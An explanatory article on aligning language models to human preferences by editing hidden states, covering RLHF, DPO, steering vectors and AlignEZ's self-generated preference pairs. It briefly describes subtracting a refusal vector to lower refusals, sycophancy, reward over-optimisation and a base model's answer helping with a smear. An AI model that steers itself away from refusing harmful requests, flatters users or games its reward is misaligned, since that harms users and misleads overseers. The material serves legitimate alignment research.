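# Aligning language models to general human preferences by editing their hidden states

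## Hidden states, human preferences and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Aligning such a model to general human preferences means making its answers more helpful, harmless and clear, so that people broadly like them better. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes the network's weights, the numbers it learned in its first training. Embedding-space editing, also called representation editing or activation steering, alters the output by changing the vectors that the network computes while it writes, and leaves the weights as they are. Its advantage is that it needs little or no training and, in some versions, no human judgements.

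Alignment often starts from a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference training, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly supplies George W. Bush but then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through preference training and other fine-tuning, responds with an answer, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and then stops. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, attributes the problem with base models to their training objective, which rewards imitation of internet text, including the insults, falsehoods and private data it contains.

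### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a series of additions. A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix, and that row is its starting vector. Every layer then adds two things to it. An attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from this token and the ones before it. A feed-forward block (often called the MLP) adds a second vector, computed from this token's own vector alone. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

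$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward block. This $h_i^l$ is the hidden state. Papers also call it an activation, a representation or an embedding. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out what follows from the formula: the hidden state at any layer is the starting vector plus every update so far, and every later component reads from that sum.

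For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so one token of the prompt gives rise to about 131,000 numbers. Only the last token's final hidden state settles what comes next. Attention looks backwards only, so the last position is the one place where information from the whole prompt can meet. The network multiplies that final vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

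$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(h_n^{L} \cdot u_v)}{\sum_w \exp(h_n^{L} \cdot u_w)}.$$

The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The formula also explains why editing a hidden state changes the text. Suppose we add a vector $d$ to the last token's hidden state after layer 20. Later layers only add to the sum, so $d$ remains in the final sum and, ignoring rescaling, contributes $d \cdot u_v$ to the score of each token $v$. This direct effect takes one multiplication to calculate. Layers 21 to 32 also take the altered state as input and compute different updates from it, which may strengthen the change or cancel it. Measuring this indirect effect requires running the model.

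"Embedding editing" here means changing hidden states during generation, but the term can also mean two other things, and the literature does not always keep them apart. One is changing word vectors, the fixed table that assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. The other is training input vectors. In prefix-tuning, as *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes it, developers train a string of vectors that is placed before the text like an invisible prompt. The string is fixed once training ends, so each new purpose needs a new one. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar scope to this section. It covers steering representations and leaves out methods that shift token embeddings or output scores. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, use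 "embedding" for the output of the feed-forward block, which their training-free method AlignEZ edits. That output is added directly to the hidden state, so the edit changes the hidden state by the same amount.

### Fine-tuning on preferences

Preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt $x$ and two answers, and someone has marked one answer, $y_c$, as better than the other, $y_r$. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

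A reward model turns such pairs into a score. Developers usually take a language model, attach a small linear layer that reads one number off its final hidden state, and train it so that the score $r$ predicts the choices:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer.

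Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a target. In the classic recipe, developers first fine-tune a base model to follow instructions, then collect pairs and train the reward model, and finally let the language model write answers, score them and shift its weights towards those that score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

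Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model optimised too hard against it gets high scores but gives worse answers. RLHF is resource-intensive because the model in training, the reward model and the frozen copy must all run. The common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adds a fourth network, a value function, which predicts partway through an answer how much reward is still to come. Besides the pairs, RLHF needs a supply of prompts and must generate fresh answers throughout training.

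Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. For any reward $r$, the best model under the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels. So the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the reward, and the loss becomes

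$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for both the better and the worse answer, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer's ratio rises relative to the worse answer's. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round change the weights most. DPO needs the pairs, the model and the frozen copy, and it generates no text during training.

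Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters that training changes, and it works with either objective. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two smaller trained matrices, giving $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. This saves most of the memory that gradients and optimiser state would use. It does not reduce the amount of data needed, and every training step still runs the whole network forwards and backwards.

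Fine-tuning on human preferences is expensive. A single human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, by Lambert's figures for 2026, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor comes to roughly $500,000. The DPO stage for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 18 hours for a full sweep of learning rates, with 64 GPUs for each job. Developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few runs. More data doesn't remove every limit either. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on comparisons alone can leave a model well short of the best achievable one, even with endless, noise-free data and unlimited computing power.

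### Measuring what people prefer

Most studies of editing report a net win. Evaluators give the same prompts to the edited model and a baseline, usually the same model without the edit, and compare each pair of answers. The net win is the share judged better minus the share judged worse. It leaves out ties, so it can hide how often an edit makes answers better or worse. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers from Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, Adila and colleagues report 4.0% wins and 3.0% losses for AlignEZ, and 17.0% wins and 16.0% losses for a rival method that adds one fixed steering vector. Both net wins are 1.0 percentage point, but AlignEZ tied with the baseline in 93% of comparisons, while the rival method tied in 67% and made answers worse almost as often as it made them better.

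A second language model usually does the judging instead of people. In the AlignEZ experiments it was GPT-4. In a widely used template that Lambert reprints, the judge model receives the user's question and both answers, with instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth and to ignore the answers' order and length. It writes a short comparison, then picks one answer or declares a tie. This method is cheap and fairly repeatable, but language models are inconsistent evaluators and favour their own answers over those of other models. Long answers did so well on automatic leaderboards that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two of the best known, added a correction for length. An edit that only made a model wordier could therefore earn a net win on an uncorrected test.

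A general preference is one that people broadly share. Nearly anyone who asks who was president in 2006 would prefer a two-sentence answer to one that digresses into plant varieties. A personal preference belongs to one user, who may want a tweet reworded as a joke when another user wants it formal. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AlignEZ approach to personal preferences with a method called Chameleon, which uses a user's past writing or ratings, sometimes only a single sample. General alignment has no such history to use, and aims for something closer to an average over many people, which can suit some of them badly. For example, labellers tend to like long, thorough answers, so preference training makes models long-winded for everyone, including users who would rather have one line.

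### Origins of the idea

The idea that a human concern might correspond to a direction in a vector space predates chatbots. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction among word vectors, then subtracted it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral. Before the subtraction, the vectors yielded analogies like "she is to midwife as he is to doctor", which ten raters marked as biased. AlignEZ adapts this technique, using good and bad answers in place of gendered words. Dathathri and colleagues moved the intervention into the running network with *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text $x$ given an attribute $a$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. A frozen language model supplies the first factor and a small classifier the second,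 and the classifier's gradient pushes the hidden states towards the attribute as the model writes. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) reports that this takes about ten gradient steps. A new attribute requires a new classifier, but the language model does not need retraining. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the field one of its names and extended it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, which are much closer to the aims of preference training.

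### The argument in five premises

Put together, these pieces suggest an argument for editing in place of training:

1. A pretrained model already represents what people prefer.
2. It can write preference pairs that express this.
3. The hidden states of the better and worse answers differ along a few stable directions.
4. Moving hidden states along these directions yields answers that people prefer.
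5. The loss in other abilities is small.

If all five hold, developers could spare themselves much fine-tuning.

The rest of the argument depends on the first premise, that a pretrained model already represents human preferences. Adila, in *Alignment, Simplified*, a blog post under the same title as the AlignEZ paper, compares the pretrained model to a radio that is already receiving the right station through static. In this comparison, retraining rebuilds the radio, whereas editing turns up the channels where the signal is strongest. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* offers some support, citing a growing number of experiments in which several kinds of fine-tuning mainly reinforced abilities the model had acquired in pretraining. Lambert is more sceptical. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but these gains do not always carry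 over to harder abilities, and the view that later training only draws out existing abilities probably holds only for light training. Leading developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. This is a good objection, but it weakens the conclusion more than the premise, because a model may represent perfectly well that people like correct proofs and still be unable to write one. Editing might therefore replace the training that shapes manner and tone, but not the training that builds skill.

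One of the middle premises can also hold while another fails. For example, a model might write excellent pairs in which the better answer is also longer. The direction that separates the better answers from the worse ones would then partly represent length, and a judge that favours long answers would report a net win. Premise 4 would appear to hold even though people liked the answers no better than before.

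"Small" in the fifth premise should be judged against fine-tuning, which also has side effects. Alibaba's developers reported that DPO improved their early Qwen models' results in human preference evaluations but worsened their results on benchmarks.

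## Whether a general human preference is a direction in hidden states

Premises 1 and 3 both rest on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its usual wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature is any property that someone might want to measure or change, such as sentiment, truthfulness or, here, being the kind of answer people like. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as a sum,

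$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where each $c_i$ is the vector for one concept that the text contains. If this is right, making an answer more polite means adding more of the politeness vector.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Transformers represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because features that aren't directions don't contradict it. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should state the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a specific model and layer and on specific texts. On that view, finding a sentiment direction in one model is little evidence that another model has a helpfulness direction.

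### Reading, control and generality

Editing with a single vector relies on three claims about preference. *Readability* means that, for some fixed vector $w$, the hidden state $h^+$ of the better answer in a pair scores higher than the hidden state $h^-$ of the worse one ($w\cdot h^+ > w\cdot h^-$) clearly more often than chance. *Control* means that adding some vector $v$ to the hidden states makes the model write answers that people prefer on average. *Generality* means that the same $v$ does this on nearly every prompt.

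Information that can be read from hidden states can't necessarily be used to control the model. Researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, from outside the model, and the model's later layers may not use what the probe finds. Probing therefore gives only an upper bound on the information a model could use, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A linear classifier distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, but 29 configurations of fixed linear edits, tried on 1,273 questions, left the model's accuracy about the same. The signal was weak, since always guessing the more common class would score 66.7%. But Liu also cites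 a study by Basu and colleagues in which a probe detected hazards in clinical triage almost perfectly, and four kinds of intervention still failed to use the signal.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which vectors make a model perform a task that the model's own unembedding matrix cannot decode from the hidden states. In five of ten such cases, a small non-linear probe could not decode the task either.

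A direction that controls a model's answers may not be general, since an edit that improves 60% of answers and spoils 40% can still help on average. On the circle of weekdays, for example, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday step to every day would be right for Monday and badly wrong for Thursday.

Park and colleagues proved that a suitable inner product links reading a concept from hidden states to controlling it, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer. The method also needs concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, such as "male" and "female". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pair. Helpfulness has none either, so the link between reading and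 control has to be tested experimentally for preferences.

### Finding a direction from labelled pairs

Suppose people have labelled $N$ preference pairs. Let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the hidden states of the better and worse answers at one layer, often taken at the last token, and let $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$. The simplest preference direction is the difference of means,

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i .$$

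Contrastive activation addition (CAA) applies this formula to matched pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave the model two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that showed a certain behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that showed its opposite. Only that letter differed, so topic and wording cancelled in the subtraction. They averaged the differences at the answer letter over many pairs, then multiplied the result by a chosen number and added it at every position after the user's prompt during generation. Ordinary preference pairs lose much of this advantage because two whole answers can differ in almost every word.

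In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the refusing option on 50 held-out questions was 0.78 without an edit. It rose to 0.86 with the refusal vector added and fell to 0.56 with it subtracted. The score for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell from 0.63 without an edit to 0.56 with the sycophancy vector subtracted. Adding that vector should have raised the score, but lowered it slightly to 0.60.

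Inference-time intervention (ITI) works inside the attention blocks. Each block consists of several heads that work in parallel. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trains a logistic-regression probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, then ranks the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation data. It edits only the top $K$ heads, shifting the output $x$ of each to

$$x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

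where $\theta$ is that head's "truthful" direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the edit strength. Panickssery and colleagues describe $\theta$ as the line joining the means of the true and false groups. On that account the probes choose where to edit, and a difference of means supplies the direction. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probes with small neural networks to choose the heads better, but still adds fixed vectors.

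Singular value decomposition (SVD) stacks the differences $d_i$ as the rows of a matrix and finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i (d_i\cdot v)^2$. Each later singular vector maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones, so SVD can supply a whole alignment subspace. The mean difference, scaled to unit length, instead maximises $\sum_i d_i\cdot v$. Because SVD squares each term, a shift away from the better answer counts as much as an equally large shift towards it. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row from every row and then applies SVD.

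### A worked example with four pairs

Suppose that hidden states have only three coordinates, which happen to measure clarity, length and formality.

| Pair | Worse answer | Better answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 4, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −3, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 3) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 3, 1) | (2, 3, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

In all four pairs, the better answer is one unit clearer. It is also much longer in pair 1, much shorter in pair 2, and different in formality in the other two. The differences in length and formality average to zero, so the mean difference is (1, 0, 0), a difference only in clarity.

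With SVD, the top singular vector is (0, 1, 0), which is pure length, because the squared differences add up to 18 for length, 4 for clarity and 2 for formality, and the cross terms cancel. This vector ranks pair 1 correctly and pair 2 wrongly, and it scores the two answers equally in pairs 3 and 4. Its sign is also arbitrary, since (0, −1, 0) fits equally well. PCA does worse because it subtracts the average difference. Every difference has the same clarity component, so the subtraction removes clarity entirely.

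The two methods agree when the shared shift is large compared with the scatter. If the better answers were three units clearer instead of one, clarity would total 36 and become the top singular vector. In the original example, keeping two singular vectors would also capture clarity, but the subspace would include length too.

The mean difference also has a weakness, because averaging removes an unwanted property only when the better answer has more of it about as often as the worse answer does. If the better answer in pair 2 were three units longer instead of shorter, the mean would be (1, 1.5, 0), with a larger component for length than for clarity.

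### Which direction works for steering

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best fixed shift in one precise sense. It brings the worse answers' states as close as possible, in mean squared distance, to those of their better partners. The proof is short, because for any vector $v$

$$\mathbb{E}\|d - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|d-\bar d\|^2 + \|\bar d - v\|^2,$$

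and only the last term depends on $v$. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference led the model to choose the refusing option on 90% of two-way questions. The figure was 80% for the weights of a trained classifier and 64% for the top principal component of the differences. On questions about seeking wealth, however, all three scored between 54% and 62%. The classifier stands for ITI in this comparison, although it lacks ITI's choice of heads. The theorem concerns only distances between hidden states, so it is no guarantee that people will like the resulting text.

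The best direction for reading is usually a poor choice for steering. The classical optimum for reading is the Fisher discriminant, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the mean difference between the two groups of states and $\Sigma$ measures how much the states vary within each group. If the groups differ by one unit on each of two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 9, the discriminant is proportional to (1, 1/9), so the noisier coordinate gets one-ninth the weight of the other. But moving a state from one group to the other requires equal shifts along both coordinates.

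*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested, in three instruction-tuned models, a series of directions running from a version of this discriminant to the mean difference. It compared the directions at the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

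Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the mismatch between probes and shifts algebraically. Both are lists of numbers, but they change differently when the units change. Halving the unit of one coordinate doubles the shift's entry, while the probe's weight must halve to give the same score. A successful preference probe therefore doesn't prove that adding its weights to the hidden state will improve answers.

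### Evidence that hidden states carry preferences

A reward model's linear layer represents preference as a direction, since the difference between two rewards is $w\cdot(h^+-h^-)$, with the same $w$ for all prompts. Developers normally train the rest of the network so that a single $w$ works. Premise 1 is a stronger claim because it requires a usable $w$ to exist before any such training.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested frozen models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. The main model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its stack of layers four times for each token. Kirin averaged its hidden states over the last 384 tokens and trained a linear probe on 32,000 pairs. On 8,000 other pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a small non-linear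 network. Always picking the longer reply was 51.8% accurate, so length alone cannot explain the result.

The paper's first version reported 95.2% accuracy for another evaluator. In that test the preferred reply always came first, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 64.7%.

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is a fine-tuned model, so the base Ouro-2.6B is a more direct test of premise 1. A linear probe scored 55.5% on the base model and 56.5% on the fine-tuned one, under an earlier procedure that gave readings several points too low. The signal seems to exist before fine-tuning, but it is faint. People disagree about such replies, so even an ideal probe would score below 100%.

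Larger models give higher accuracy. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, froze Gemma-2-9b-it and trained a single linear head on about 550,000 pairs of answers. The head chose the better answer in 75.9% of cases on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Gemma-2-9b-it had already gone through instruction training, so this result is stronger evidence that preference can be read from the hidden states of a finished assistant than from those of a pretrained model.

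All these probes were tested on held-out pairs, a lenient standard that *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, calls weak decodability. Strong decodability requires the same probe to keep working after someone deliberately changes the input. For preferences, one could rewrite a reply to be longer but no better and check that its score doesn't change. Accuracy on pairs also doesn't guarantee that a probe is useful in practice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on frozen vision-language representations makes a strong reward model, but higher accuracy on preference pairs did not always lead to better selection from several candidate outputs.

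Other evidence comes from distances between hidden states. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that answers with more similar deep-layer states tend to get closer rewards. In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) compared the states of chosen and rejected answers to mathematics questions. In many pairs, the two states were far apart in the middle and later layers, with low cosine similarity, and they infer that the differences mostly share a direction. This doesn't follow, because differences can be large and still point in different directions, as in pairs 1 and 2 of the worked example, whose differences have equal length but point in largely opposite directions. Testing for a shared direction requires measuring the cosine between one pair's difference and another's. Their steering results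 are better evidence, since vectors from about 100 pairs improved scores in mathematics and coding, but each vector served one kind of task.

### Refusal and general preference

Refusal is the standard example of successful steering, but it is a much narrower concept than preference, since an answer either declines a request or attempts it. Panickssery and colleagues found that refusing and complying examples separate suddenly at layer 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Liu measured how much of a concept's vector is specific to that concept rather than shared with a general direction from incorrect to correct answers. The specific share was 0.999 for refusal and at most 0.21 for medical reasoning failures. Steering along the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Two concepts are a small sample, but general preference probably overlaps with the shared direction more than refusal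 does, because people's preferences depend partly on accuracy.

General preference combines accuracy, tone, length and safety, and their weights depend on the prompt. For example, suppose one prompt in ten is harmful, and the better answer refuses harmful prompts and complies with harmless ones, while the worse answer does the opposite. The difference between the better and worse answers along the refusal direction is then +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. The average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so an edit along the mean difference makes the model less inclined to refuse any prompt, including harmful ones. If both answers to harmless prompts comply, the average is +0.1, and the edit makes the model slightly more inclined to refuse every prompt. Both problems can occur even when refusal is perfectly linear, because people prefer refusal on some prompts and compliance on others.

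### Non-linear and context-dependent preferences

Many qualities of an answer, such as length and bluntness, are best in moderation. Suppose that better answers have length 0 on some scale, while half of the worse ones have length −2 and half +2. The mean difference is zero, and no linear score based on length does better than chance, although the square of the length separates the groups perfectly. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that two groups can differ in variance even when their means are the same. The paper proposes sending hidden states through a fixed random non-linear layer into a larger space, adding a mean difference there and mapping the result back.

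It is unclear how much this matters for preference. In Kirin's data, a non-linear network beat a linear probe by only 2.3 points when both received the same inputs, so most of the small signal was linear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats a similar gap between non-linear and linear decoding, when it is large, as a sign that steering is unlikely to work.

A more serious problem is that the best direction depends on context. From the formula for token probabilities, the log-probability of token $a$ minus that of token $b$ is $h\cdot(u_a-u_b)$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are their columns in the unembedding matrix. The ideal direction at the last layer for favouring $a$ over $b$ is therefore $u_a-u_b$, which is different for "yes" over "no" than for "Paris" over "Rome". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that using one direction for all examples requires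 a further approximation. A fixed vector also doesn't adjust for how much of a behaviour is already present, an objection that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes to CAA. For example, adding a vector that shortens answers may improve a rambling answer but spoil one that is already short.

Suppose two people ask how long to boil an egg. One is standing at the stove and needs a number, while the other has never cooked and needs to hear about the size of the egg, the starting temperature of the water and how to stop the cooking. Both would call the right answer "helpful", but they want different lengths. If such users are equally common, their length differences cancel in the mean difference, and the edit leaves length unchanged. If 70% want the fuller answer, the mean is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the full difference, so the edit lengthens everyone's answer and leaves the other 30%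 worse off.

One reply is to use several directions. Yao and colleagues note that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. The circle of weekdays, for example, fits in a plane. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests the related hypothesis that all information about a concept lies in a linear subspace. For at least one concept, in two language models, editing hidden states within such a subspace controlled the generated word precisely.

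Luo and colleagues looked for preference subspaces by applying PCA to the differences between chosen and rejected answers. In a reward model built on Gemma-2B, the first component scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a trained head (73.3%). PCA did much worse in Im and Li's tests, probably because reward training had already made preference the largest source of variation in Luo's model. Other components specialised in particular qualities. The best of 100 scored 79.8% on user-friendliness and 96.4% on humour, against 50.6% and 69.0% for the trained head, but these scores are inflated because the best component was chosen on the test data. In a fairer test, the components were weighted using five labelled examples of each quality, and average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. Randomly chosen directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so much of the gain came from knowing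 which quality mattered rather than from PCA. Some of the qualities also conflict, since the weights for scientific rigour correlated negatively (−0.46) with those for chat.

The other reply is to choose the directions for each prompt, as AlignEZ does. MetaSteer goes further and trains small additions to the attention matrices, so that the shift depends on the text so far. On AxBench, a test of steering towards given concepts, it scored 1.55 out of 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting. But MetaSteer loses the main advantage of using the mean difference, which is that no training is needed.

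Choosing an edit for each prompt can resolve the egg example only when the prompt contains a clue to what the user wants, such as "quick, the water's boiling". If both users type exactly the same words, the model computes the same hidden states, so any edit that depends only on those states, linear or not, is the same for both. Serving both users would require more information, such as an earlier message or a note about the user.

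## Preference pairs that the model writes itself

The preference directions so far came from examples that people had labelled. Premise 2 would make the labellers unnecessary, because if a model can write a good answer and a bad one on request, we already know which is which. AlignEZ depends on this premise, which is a strong assumption because the method starts from base models, which have never been trained to follow requests.

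### How AlignEZ makes a pair

Adila and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the base model sentences to finish. For a writing task, the program takes the user's query, adds "You are a creative assistant. Your answer to this query should:" and lets the model complete the sentence with a trait. It repeats the step with "Pretend you are a dull and boring assistant". The model then answers the query twice, once with each trait attached, and the answer written with the good trait becomes the preferred one in the pair. The keywords describing the assistants change with the task. For red-teaming prompts, which try to extract harmful answers, they are "responsible and safety-first" and "malicious".

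The traits that Llama 3.1 8B wrote are mostly sensible. For mathematics and coding, typical good traits were explaining the solution in steps and avoiding jargon, and a typical bad one was "Give the wrong answer". Others are odd, such as "Convince the user of your ethics and care for their safety", which was listed as a good trait for mathematics. Using natural language to sound human was listed as a bad trait for commonsense questions, though most people would welcome it.

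A base model often ignores the trait and writes much the same answer twice, so Adila and colleagues drop pairs whose answers are too close together in embedding space. They cite work by Razin and colleagues, which found that training on such pairs can make the worse answer more likely. That risk applies to fine-tuning, but near-identical answers do little damage to an edit based on SVD, because a difference one-tenth as long gets one-hundredth of the weight. The filter also doesn't remove pairs whose answers differ greatly in the wrong way.

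*RLCD: Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a full example of a pair made by a similar method. A user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make an insulting claim about a person. The base model LLaMA-7B answers twice, from prompts that differ only in a short description of the assistant, for example "harmless" versus "harmful". The better answer calls the claim "a bad idea for multiple reasons", saying that it is probably false and could have serious consequences for the person's life. The worse one begins "By all means, please do" and adds that "the Internet never forgets!" When the same model answered twice from one neutral prompt, both answers helped with the smear, and neither was much better than the other.

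Yang and colleagues recommend making the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the answers differ in little besides the target quality. AlignEZ matches its prompts less closely, since only the bad assistant's prompt contains the word "Pretend" and the model invents new traits for every query. This makes the pairs more varied, but the two answers can also differ in more ways besides quality.

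### How often the better answer is better

To check the pairs, Adila and colleagues scored both answers with Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. If the prompts had no effect, the intended better answer would score higher in 50% of pairs. In the paper's main table the figure lies between 55.8% and 71.8%. The appendix covers all four base models and has a wider range:

| Base model | Maths and coding | Reasoning | Writing | Red-teaming |
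|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.9% | 59.9% | 56.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.5% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 53.4% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 73.6% |

The average is 61%. The paper's text states that every figure is above 55%, but two of the sixteen are lower, and one of those is below chance. Even in that case, the better answers had a higher average score (0.298 against 0.268), which is possible if they won by larger margins than they lost by. However, the table lists the same two averages for the 1B model, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

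Larger models wrote clearer red-teaming pairs but less clear mathematics pairs, possibly because stronger models write more convincing wrong answers. One bad trait from Llama 3.1 8B was that the answer should be "difficult to distinguish from a correct response", and a reward model may well miss an error hidden on purpose.

An earlier version of the AlignEZ paper tested the pairs without a reward model. Adila and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the good answers from the bad ones by their embeddings, then measured accuracy on held-out pairs. AlignEZ generally improved the model more where the classifier was more accurate. The relation was strongest for Mistral and had exceptions for both Llama models. This suggests that classifier accuracy could help predict, with little compute, whether editing will work. However, a classifier can score well by detecting any consistent difference between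 the answers, including one that people don't care about.

### What averaging can repair

Pairs that are right only 60% of the time can still yield a good direction. Suppose the difference between the two answers, measured along the true preference direction, is +1 when the pair is right and −1 when it is wrong. The expected difference is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which has the correct sign. The standard deviation for a single pair is 0.98, so the mean of $N$ independent pairs has a standard error of $0.98/\sqrt{N}$. The mean has the wrong sign about 15% of the time with 25 pairs and about 2% of the time with 100.

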